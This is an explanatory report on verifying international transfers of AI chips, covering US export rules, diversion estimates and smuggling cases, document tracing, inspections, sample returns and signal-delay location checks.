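# Verifying international transfers of AI chips and computing power, and the political limits on sharing them

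## AI chips, computing power and what it means to transfer them

An international transfer of AI computing power is a sale, gift or rental that gives organisations in one country the use of specialised processors whose export another country controls. The sending state is the one whose law controls the export or the access, and the receiving state is the one where the chips arrive or whose organisations rent them. So far the sending state has usually been the United States, because most advanced AI chips fall under American export law. The sending state wants to know where the chips are, who uses them and for what, while the receiving state wants to know that the chips are genuine and will keep working. These questions became pressing in October 2022, when the United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.

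### Why AI models need thousands of chips

An AI chip is a processor specialised for multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the results, which takes up most of the computing time of modern AI models. The usual example is the H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes it as a single logic die (the piece of silicon that does the computing) with five stacks of fast memory. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and draws up to 700 watts, according to its datasheet (NVIDIA, 2024). The later H200 has the same die and six stacks of better memory.

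One such chip does close to a thousand trillion operations per second, which is far too slow to train a large model alone. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, set 10^26 operations as the threshold at which developers had to report a training run to the government. A single H100 at full speed would need about 3,200 years to do that many. Finishing in 100 days would take nearly 12,000 H100s at full speed, and many more in practice, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

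Running a finished model takes fewer chips than training it, but rarely just one. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes. Holding one copy fills the memory of 25 H100s, and answering questions requires additional memory.

The chips working on a model constantly exchange intermediate results, so builders mount them four or eight to a server, join them with very fast links and fill data centres with the servers. Monitoring only the largest data centres could still miss a large training run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites with 5,000 chips each, which they count as a small-to-medium amount, could carry out such a run together over a network.

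### Who controls the supply

Nvidia designs its chips in California but has no factory that could make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes the chips, using lithography machines that only one firm, ASML in the Netherlands, can build. The fast memory comes almost entirely from two South Korean companies and an American one. Other plants then join the memory and logic chips in a step called advanced packaging. Each stage takes enormous capital and years of practice, so few firms are left at each, and a handful of governments can decide who gets the chips.

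When manufacturing capacity is scarce, each chip made for one customer also means one fewer for others. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* points out that Nvidia's older Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and its newer Blackwell chips compete for much of the same memory, logic and packaging capacity.

Many server makers, distributors, resellers and freight forwarders, spread across many countries, handle the chips after they leave the packaging plant. The supply chain narrows again at the data centres. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues observe that a few countries hold most of the data centres built for AI. They think most states will be unable to build such sites for several years because of the energy, engineering and institutions required.

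Transfers of chips are easier to verify than transfers of data or algorithms, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, whereas data and algorithms can be copied freely. Harack and colleagues estimate that only a few million cutting-edge AI chips exist. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should track chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on finding hidden data centres.

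### Measuring computing power

American export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP: the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. (The legal text counts multiply-and-add steps and doubles them, which comes to the same thing.)

For the H100 the sum is short but has a trap in it. The datasheet from NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros that the programmer has arranged in a set pattern. TPP leaves the shortcut out, and without it the speed is half as high, about 989 trillion. So

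TPP of an H100 ≈ 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The chip runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 gives the same result. Because the score multiplies speed by bit length, a manufacturer cannot change it by quoting the speed for a different number format.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, under the 2023 version of the rules a chip neither designed nor marketed for data centres is controlled only if its TPP is at least 4,800. Data-centre chips are controlled at lower TPPs, depending also on their performance density, the computing power per unit of chip area. The H100 is a data-centre chip with a TPP more than three times 4,800, so it is clearly controlled. For servers and whole shipments, exporters add up the chips' TPPs to get an aggregate TPP, which is roughly 127,000 for a server with eight H100s.

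TPP doesn't account for memory, which is a real weakness. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, yet the H200 is better at running models because its memory supplies data to the processor faster. A January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) addresses this by setting two limits for the chips it covers: a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

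### Four ways to share computing power

A state can share AI computing power with another by letting it own the chips, rent them, or use only what they produce. These arrangements differ mainly in how much control the sender keeps.

| Form of sharing | Where the chips are | What the sending state keeps control of |
|---|---|---|
| Sale or gift of chips | Receiving state | The licence terms, and future deliveries and support |
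| Rental from a data centre in a third country | Third country | Legal obligations on the operator, who holds the machines |
| Rental from a data centre in the sending state | Sending state | The machines themselves, and the power to cut off a customer |
| Access to a finished model only | Usually the sending state | The machines and the model; the customer sends requests and gets answers |

Lawyers call both kinds of rental remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an alert from an American law firm, defines this as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre without receiving any hardware, software or technology. Third-country rental grew partly as a way around the ban on sales. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers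 of AI chips in the mid-2020s, as data centres there served Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent time on them.

According to Harack and colleagues, a receiving state can rent computing power inside the sending state in two ways. Its own agents can run part of a data centre under agreed controls, or its organisations can be customers of a cloud service. The cloud arrangement gives the sending state more control over daily operation.

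Customers normally access a finished model through an API, a connection that lets their software send questions to the model and get replies. A sender that transfers the model file itself gives up more than it would by sending a crate of chips, because whoever holds the file can copy it without limit.

The receiver lacks whatever control the sender keeps. Harack and colleagues note that a receiving state may think it dangerous to build public services on an API that another government can switch off, and that only a political commitment can reassure the receiving state.

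### How an American export licence works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the American rules on exporting goods with both civilian and military uses. According to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item's classification, the destination country, the end user and the end use. Exporters first classify the item, using code 3A090 for chips above the performance thresholds and 4A090 for computers that contain them.

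Whether a transfer needs a licence also depends on the destination and the recipient. In late 2026 the requirement covers China, Russia and other countries in three American control groups, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a raised risk of diversion. Diversion is the movement of chips, or access to them, to an unauthorised place, holder or use. The rules classify a recipient by where its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Chinese company's subsidiary counts as Chinese wherever it is.

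If the sale needs a licence, the exporter applies and officials review the application under a published policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of denial for China and the other countries under an American arms embargo, and a presumption of approval for most other applications. Case-by-case review falls between these two presumptions, and since January 2026 it has applied to chips for China under the two ceilings described above. A licence may also carry conditions. For those chips, the conditions include customer screening, independent testing in the United States and limits on who may use the hardware remotely, so the exporter's duties continue after delivery.

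American export controls still apply to AI chips when they move between or within foreign countries. BIS regulates exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers from one holder to another inside a foreign country. An H100 made in Taiwan might never enter the United States, but it is still covered by the foreign direct product rule. This rule extends American jurisdiction to goods made abroad when they are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a plant that depends on such technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the version for advanced chips applies to destinations worldwide. If a Malaysian firm imports servers containing such chips and sells them to a neighbouring firm, which then ships them to Shenzhen, all three steps fall under American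 rules. The last would need an American licence even though both seller and buyer are foreign.

US export rules can apply to chips in other countries, but enforcing them there is harder. American officials cannot enter a warehouse in Kuala Lumpur without Malaysian consent, and a reseller who intends to break the rules will not apply for a licence.

Renting out computing power fitted this system badly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. In November 2026, its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for part of that business.

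### Two things to verify

Harack and colleagues divide the checking of any such deal into two tasks: confirming that the resource passes from the sending state to the receiving state, and then protecting it against diversion, resale and further spread.

The first task mostly serves the receiver. A receiver of chips wants the agreed number, with no tampering, and Harack and colleagues suggest controls along the supply chain and perhaps a chip registry, which would record each chip's owner and location. A renter worries that the provider will read its data or secretly supply less computing power than promised. The second task serves the sender, but the receiver does most of the work, because it has to show that its data centres still have the chips or that its organisations do not resell their access.

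Verifying that the chips stay protected looks much harder than verifying delivery. Delivery happens once, and the receiver can open the crates and count the chips. Protection has to last as long as the chips are worth diverting, and verifying it means proving that no chip has left and nobody has resold access. Renting out chips that stay in the sending state removes much of the physical problem, but renters could still resell access.

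The parties have to agree on how much proof is enough. Harack and colleagues imagine a flawless verification system that covers 80 per cent of a state's hardware and ask how worried the other side should be about the rest. They offer no general answer, and remark that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. They therefore rate chip sharing as verifiable today, provided the sending state finds the remaining risk of misuse tolerable.

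Harack et al. and Scher and Thiergart both use "verification" to mean finding out whether the other party keeps to the rules. Enforcement is how a state responds to what it finds. In an American enforcement case from August 2025, prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with using a California company, ALX Solutions, to send AI chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. Verification was also involved, since the company had failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore, according to Morrison Foerster's account of the complaint. Fines, prison and the loss of export licences may well deter other smugglers, but they do not bring back chips already in China.

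Some proposed hardware would let a sender transfer chips and keep some control over their computing power. Harack and colleagues describe chips that need remote permission to run at full capability, so a sender that discovered a breach could withhold permission and slow the chips down from abroad. A receiving state that had paid for the chips would be exposed to such a slowdown even if it never broke a rule.

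## Checking shipments by records, inspections and sample returns

For now, a state that wants to know where its exported chips went has to rely on paperwork, site visits and serial numbers. Tracking them is hard because a chip may pass through several companies before anyone switches it on. Hardware that would let the exporting state slow the chips down remotely is still a proposal.

### From the designer to the data centre

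Nvidia sells some AI chips directly to the firms that will use them, and others through distributors or server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo. According to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a few large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, supply many small resellers around the world, who then sell to the final customers.

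Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they know the reseller intends to divert them. But under BIS guidance, exporters must ask questions when a transaction shows a warning sign. Once a foreign reseller owns the chips, tracing them through its books may be impractical without help from the reseller's government.

Most known diversion starts with a sale that looks lawful. In a Texas case, prosecutors said that a shell company with almost no assets bought H100s and H200s from a North Carolina supplier and misdescribed them on the shipping papers (KEDT, *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China*, 2025). Florida prosecutors allege that two men set up a fake property company that sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia (Fortune, 2026). Chips can also leave after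 they reach a data centre. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November 2026 that some parties had rented space in local data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them (The Vanguard USA, *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*, 2026).

### How many chips get through

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the best recent estimate of how much AI computing power has been smuggled into China. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one.) The median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

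Epoch AI's researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The export-side estimate started with cases reported in indictments and press investigations, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers reduced this total to account for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up on the assumption that journalists and authorities detect about a quarter of all diversion, with a possible range of 10 to 80 per cent. This gave a median of about 530,000. For the China-side estimate, they multiplied the number of dealers in smuggled chips (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by sales per dealer (roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year) and added an allowance for buyers who use no dealer, which gave about 700,000. The final figure combines the two estimates, with more weight on the export side.

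The two results overlap, which is somewhat reassuring, but the evidence is weaker than the agreement suggests. Some of the same chips are probably counted in both. Two cases, Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of the listed total. The Megaspeed entry is based on a discrepancy. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly that the other 50,000 are in China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none are. The detection rate is a guess based partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

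An earlier estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had a median of around 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS 2025). Epoch AI borrowed much of its dealer model from that work, so the similarity of their results for 2024 is weak confirmation. Still, even the bottom of Epoch AI's range means that existing checks missed a very large number of chips.

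### Following the paperwork

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten checks they think the United States could put in place within about a year. Five use records, people or cameras to look for the chips.

| Check | What a good result shows | Access needed | Avellar and Grunewald's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | The records of a shipment agree with one another | Not invasive | Low |
| On-site inspection | The chips were there on the day | Invasive | High |
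| Fixed cameras | The equipment stayed in view | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Medium |
| Auditor-directed video | The chips were in front of the camera during the call | Relatively invasive | Medium |
| Random return requests | A named chip was close at hand | Relatively invasive | High |

A "high" rating means that a check is hard to evade for state-linked buyers, companies using intermediaries, and brokers set up to divert chips. A sophisticated actor can get round a "medium" check, and an actor with moderate resources can defeat a "low" check alone. Avellar and Grunewald say the ratings are their own judgements. Nobody has tested the checks against people trying to cheat.

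An auditor traces documents by picking a random sample of exported chips and following each from the manufacturer to the data centre. The auditor first compares the licence with the purchase order, the invoice and the customs filing to check that the parties, quantities and destination match, then compares those papers with the carrier's tracking data and the receiving warehouse's logs. Document tracing is cheap, software can do much of it, and nobody has to enter a building.

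The method fails when someone has falsified the documents consistently. It also cannot track shipments once an independent foreign reseller takes over, so Avellar and Grunewald see its main use as confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries do not sell directly to prohibited customers.

Public records can still expose careless smugglers. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit organisation that investigates illicit networks, used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, far less than the billions in the Super Micro indictment. C4ADS could count only chips named explicitly in the records, and it says its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

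### Visiting the site

Before an on-site inspection, the operator sends the inspector its licence, a plan of the racks and a list of serial numbers. At the data centre, the inspector counts and photographs the equipment, checks the serial numbers of a random sample against the list, and reports any discrepancies.

Visits are the most direct of these checks and the most demanding, because they require trained people and travel, and the operator has to open its premises and inventory to outsiders. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore reserve visits for high-risk exports and for cases where a less demanding check has raised a doubt. One such check could time how fast a chip answers a signal, which gives a rough estimate of its distance.

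The inspector also has to know what should be there. BIS has records of what exporters have shipped to a customer over time, but these do not show what the customer has now, and its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. BIS requires such logs, and reports twice a year, from data centres it has approved in advance. Avellar and Grunewald suggest it could extend this requirement to others. Even without a log, an inspector can sometimes tell that something is wrong, since a small building cannot house tens of thousands of servers.

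Site visits have had mixed results in practice. In the ALX Solutions case, a failed end-use check in Singapore formed part of the evidence against the exporter. In another case, a broker arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia's own staff, yet Epoch AI counts its 2,400 chips among those smuggled.

Inspections of declared sites also cannot show what is happening at undeclared ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, relied heavily on visits to declared facilities in the 1980s and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. It later began to judge each state on a wider range of information. Avellar and Grunewald apply the same lesson to chips and recommend that inspectors combine visits with other evidence, because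 finding no violations at one data centre does not show what is in another.

### Watching by video

Fixed cameras can monitor a site between inspectors' visits. The IAEA already watches nuclear material with cameras in containers that reveal tampering, and United Nations inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. In a data centre, each camera would be in view of another, so anyone who interfered with one would be recorded by the other. A secret key in each camera's hardware would prove which camera recorded the footage.

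Once installed, cameras cost less than repeated visits and disturb the operator less. They are especially vulnerable to synthetic video, because software can now generate a convincing live picture of a compliant server room. Avellar and Grunewald suggest adding laser scanners that detect movement around the equipment, so that a cheat would have to fool several systems at once. The cameras the IAEA uses are not on general sale. Avellar and Grunewald found one commercial model that seemed suitable, but could not confirm that it records its own location and the time.

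Auditor-directed video needs no installation. An employee carries a camera through the data centre while the auditor watches live, chooses the route, names racks to open and asks for particular serial numbers. Unpredictable requests, such as asking the employee to hold up a code the auditor has just supplied, make it harder to play a prepared recording. The auditor sees only what the camera shows during the call, and the person holding the camera works for the company under inspection.

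### Asking for chips back

The most unusual proposal would require owners to send in chips for inspection. BIS would keep a registry of serial numbers and owners, draw some numbers at random and ask for those chips within, say, 24 to 48 hours. The owner would send them by an established courier to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would check each chip and return it. A late or missing chip would prompt an investigation.

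A sample return is a strong check because staff receive the chip itself. An owner who must produce one particular chip can't substitute a forged document or a staged room. Meeting the deadline is only limited evidence of where the chip was kept, since a parcel can cross several borders in two days. The courier's record of where it collected the chip is therefore important.

Avellar and Grunewald expect owners to face only a little disruption. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of faults. BIS could lend substitutes while the chips were away. The embassies would bear a heavier burden because they would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica or a swapped serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore,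 Thailand and Malaysia. A registry that also covered re-exports would need help from foreign governments that may not want to give it.

### How large a sample has to be

Nobody needs to check every chip to discover a large loss. Suppose that 5 per cent of the chips on a data centre's inventory are missing. A randomly chosen chip then has a 95 per cent chance of being present, and the chance that all *n* chips in a sample are present is 0.95ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap, the inspector needs

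0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

A random sample of 59 chips is enough to detect a 5 per cent loss with 95 per cent confidence, whether the site holds 10,000 chips or 100,000. But 5 per cent of 100,000 is 5,000 chips, as many as a whole site in the networked training run that worried Scher and Thiergart. Detecting a 1 per cent loss with the same confidence takes a sample of 299 chips, and a 0.1 per cent loss takes 2,995.

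These figures assume that the inventory is accurate. If the owner has left the diverted chips off the list, every chip in the sample will be where it should be. A sample drawn from the 86,000 processors that Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites could not have revealed the other 50,000, which were found only by checking against import figures. An out-of-date list can instead cause a false alarm. At the replacement rate in the supercomputing study, an honest operator with a year-old list would have about a 23 per cent chance of showing at least one gap in a sample of 59.

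The inspector also has to choose at random, and the owner must not learn of the choice early enough to prepare. Drawing whole servers is easier than drawing individual chips, but it weakens the result. Eight servers hold 64 chips, but if chips disappear a server at a time, the inspector has made only eight draws, and the chance of finding a 5 per cent loss falls to 34 per cent.

Finally, inspectors have to recognise fakes. Suppose that a replica stands in for every missing chip and that inspectors spot one replica in ten. Each draw has a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing the fraud, and a sample of 59 chips has only about a 26 per cent chance of doing so. Restoring the chance of detection to 95 per cent would require a sample of 598 chips, or a better way of telling real chips from replicas.

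### The Super Micro case

An American indictment from March 2026 describes fraud of this kind. The defendants are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they had a company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, many of which went on to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there within a few weeks in spring 2025.

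If the allegations are true, the scheme evaded several of the checks described above. False documents named the Southeast Asian company as the final user. When the manufacturer's compliance team audited a rented warehouse in August 2025, the servers it found were non-working replicas with copied labels. Some of the same replicas were allegedly used later to try to pass a Commerce Department inspection. According to *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026), one auditor never went to the warehouse. The indictment alleges that he was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment at the buyer's expense, while Sun supplied photos and videos.

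A larger sample would not have helped an inspector who only read labels. If the real servers had already left, as prosecutors allege, switching on just one of the units in the warehouse would probably have exposed the scheme. Avellar and Grunewald, who discuss the case, recommend that inspectors test whether equipment works, look for tampered labels and check the credentials of the people who receive them. A stronger test is attestation, in which a running chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. The "high" rating for on-site inspection seems fair if inspectors run such tests, but too generous if they only check serial numbers. A rough comparison of the orders with the buyer's premises might also have raised suspicion, since prosecutors say the company could neither store nor use so many servers.

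Much of this remains unproven. Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). A court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*). Liaw's trial has been moved to March 2027 (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says the defendants' alleged conduct broke its rules. After an internal investigation, the company dismissed some employees for breaching its policies (Fortune, 2026).

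### Who would do the checking

BIS struggles to carry out even its existing checks, which Avellar and Grunewald blame on a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would be enough. The request is smaller than the value of the servers that allegedly went to China in those few weeks of 2025.

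*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for spending more on people. It calls for more investigators, officials posted to the main transit countries and more rigorous end-use checks abroad, and argues that tracking features in the chips cannot replace these measures.

Avellar and Grunewald would rather bring in private auditors. BIS would accredit firms to trace documents, visit data centres and direct video inspections, and would handle suspicious cases itself. Inspections could then grow without a matching increase in government staff. No such accreditation exists yet, and BIS would have to build a secure way to share the confidential customs filings that auditors would need.

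The reliability of the audits would depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors. A firm that relies on fees from the companies it inspects has a reason to be lenient, and the absent auditor described in the Super Micro indictment adds to the doubt. BIS could repeat a random share of the audits and withdraw accreditation from firms that had missed something obvious, but it would again need its own inspectors.

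### What receiving governments record

A receiving government can inspect warehouses on its own territory and compel local companies to show their records. Singapore is investigating possible false declarations in server purchases. Its ministry complained in November 2026 that Super Micro had cooperated only to a limited extent, which the company disputes, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*.

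Malaysia has gone further towards keeping regular records. In July 2025 it added requirements for the export, transit and transshipment of high-performance AI chips of American origin, as The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports. It now plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of AI processors they import. Johari has said that American authorities can ask his government for confirmation.

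Johari's ministry does not yet have details of the data centres' customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The planned disclosure covers only processors under American export controls. The data centre bill should reach Parliament in 2027. Some operators rent space and power to customers who bring their own machines, so they may not know who uses those machines. Most operators have also promised their customers confidentiality. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, suggests a secure reporting channel that would let officials identify the affected facilities without exposing commercial secrets.

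Electricity figures would help a little. Fifty thousand H100s at full load draw 35 megawatts before cooling and other equipment, so a site using only 5 megawatts could not be running that many at full load. But Tom's Hardware, as cited by The Vanguard USA, considers it "virtually impossible" to work out an exact number of chips from power use. The minister has not said whether operators must report models and serial numbers or whether officials will visit. Without serial numbers, nobody could match the Malaysian count against American export records chip by chip, or use it to draw the random sample that an inspection needs.

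## Measuring a chip's location by signal delay

Once a chip is running and connected to a network, its owner can show roughly where it is without admitting an inspector or sending the chip to an embassy. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check "high", as they do on-site inspections and random return requests, and it is the only one of the three they class as not invasive.

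Brass and Aarne set out the method for AI chips in 2024 in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Researchers had designed most earlier versions to catch cloud companies that moved customers' data abroad in breach of contract. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*).

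### From a reply time to a distance

The manufacturer first gives each chip its own secret key and records a matching public key, which can check the chip's signatures but cannot produce them. On Nvidia's chips the secret key is on the die itself, according to a security specialist quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The check itself then takes four steps:

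1. A landmark, meaning a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature against the public key.
4. The landmark works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time, and halves it because the signal had to go out and back.

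In symbols,

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2.

Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot reuse a reply recorded earlier in Singapore. The signature shows which chip answered. The landmark does all the timing, so nobody has to trust the chip's clock.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip after 3 milliseconds. Light in a vacuum covers 300 km per millisecond, so the chip is at most 300 × 3 / 2 = 450 km away. Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to 300 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore. A reply from a chip there would take at least 13 milliseconds even if the signal travelled in a straight line through a vacuum, and at least 20 through fibre.

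The measured delay includes the time the chip spends signing, and each millisecond of that adds 150 km to the vacuum limit. A verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but an owner who made the chip sign faster could then move it further away without anyone noticing.

Assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum is the more secure choice, because no signal can go faster, whereas a determined cheat might beat the fibre speed with a radio or laser link. But the vacuum speed gives such wide circles of possible locations that many chips with honest owners would fail the check. After some experiments with real reply times, IAPS guessed that this could happen in more than half of cases.

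In one of its own examples, a chip in Tokyo answers a landmark in Osaka with a one-way time of 4.665 milliseconds. If the signal travelled at fibre speed, the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. If it travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip could be up to 1,400 km away. Shanghai is only about 1,350 km from Osaka, so the test could no longer rule out China. A landmark in Tokyo would solve this, because the reply would come back much sooner.

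### Why a slow reply proves nothing

In the second half of the same example, the Japanese buyer has resold the chip to a company in Shanghai. The one-way time to Osaka is now 24.24 milliseconds, so the chip could be anywhere within 4,848 km of Osaka. That circle includes both Shanghai and Tokyo, so the chip could be in China, but the test doesn't prove that it is.

Internet traffic often takes detours and waits in queues. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki and covered 11,050 km, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart. A round trip from Seoul to Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one from Seoul to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. An owner can also delay replies on purpose. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), a paper on identifying rented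 chips, calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence" because a dishonest host can lengthen the delay but cannot shorten it below the true travel time.

The verifier therefore has to require proof that each chip is close to where it should be, and treat a failure as a reason to investigate further. Congestion can only add time, so a landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply. If a whole site still fails, the verifier may need to test it from a nearer landmark before sending an inspector. A sudden change in a chip's usual reply time is also worth asking about, although the network operator may just have rerouted the traffic.

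More ambitious systems estimate a chip's position by combining delays from several landmarks and treating longer delays as longer distances. This makes them much easier to fool. IAPS cites experiments in which added delays shifted the estimated position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 per cent chance of going undetected. A private fibre line causes the opposite error. It avoids the usual detours, so a system calibrated on ordinary internet traffic will estimate that the chip is closer than it is. The simple distance limit resists both tricks, because extra delay only widens the circle in which the chip could be, and a limit based on the full speed of light in fibre already allows for a perfect private line.

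Precision depends mostly on how close the nearest honest landmark is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports locating a recent Nvidia chip to within 79 km where landmarks were dense, but an older one only to within 298 km where the nearest landmark was farther away. Both results are precise enough to distinguish Singapore from Hainan, but not Gdańsk in Poland from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, about 100 km away. To rule out Kaliningrad, a landmark in Gdańsk would need replies in under a millisecond.

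### Why not satellites or internet addresses

Satellite positioning is far more precise, with errors of 3 to 100 metres, but it is poorly suited to this task. The signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre. The device also calculates its own position from the signals it receives, so anyone who feeds it false signals can control the location it reports. IAPS cites one attack that needed about $200 of equipment, and another in which researchers at the University of Texas steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting a problem.

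Internet addresses are even weaker evidence of a chip's location. A verifier can look up where an address is registered, but the chip's owner can route traffic through a machine in another country so that the verifier sees that machine's address. In one demonstration, a researcher fooled this kind of location system for less than $120.

Delay measurements locate a chip to within 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method and the landmarks. This is less precise than a phone's map, but export rules mostly depend on which country a chip is in. Faking a quick reply requires either the chip's secret key or control of a landmark, and neither is easy to obtain.

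### Chips that do not answer

The check works only once the chip is installed, switched on and connected, so it cannot detect chips being diverted on the way from the factory to the data centre. This is a serious gap, because much of the known diversion happened during shipping or soon afterwards.

A chip's failure to respond can still be informative if a registry records where each chip should be and when it should first report. If the allegations in the Super Micro case are true, the replicas could not have signed a challenge, and the real chips were too far away to answer a landmark in Southeast Asia in time. A deadline for the first reply would probably have revealed a problem before any auditor arranged a visit, although the servers would already have been in China.

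A chip can also fail to respond for legitimate reasons. It may be in storage, broken, or running in a data centre that its operator keeps off the internet for security. Somebody then has to visit, or at least ask for a video tour.

A registry also makes false locations harder to maintain, because a smuggler has to make a chip appear to be at its registered address rather than just hide that it is in China. According to IAPS, this is feasible only if the chip is really within a few hundred kilometres of that address. A chip registered in Canada but running in South Africa would be very hard to disguise.

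These location tests don't show who is using the chip. A chip in an approved Malaysian data centre will pass every test even if a Chinese company is renting it.

### Stolen keys and dishonest landmarks

The signature proves only that whoever answered has the chip's secret key. If an attacker extracts the key, a decoy in Singapore can answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its key storage to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip, who might recover the key with specialised laboratory equipment.

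They propose identifying chips by small manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes the processing units inside a chip race to read and increase a shared counter. The order in which the units reach the counter differs from chip to chip. It also changes with a number the verifier supplies, so an old result can't be reused for a new challenge. The manufacturer would record sample results before selling the chip, and the verifier would compare later results with those samples. In a test on 24 H200s, the program matched 98.8 per cent of single runs to the right chip, and all of them when it used the better of two runs.

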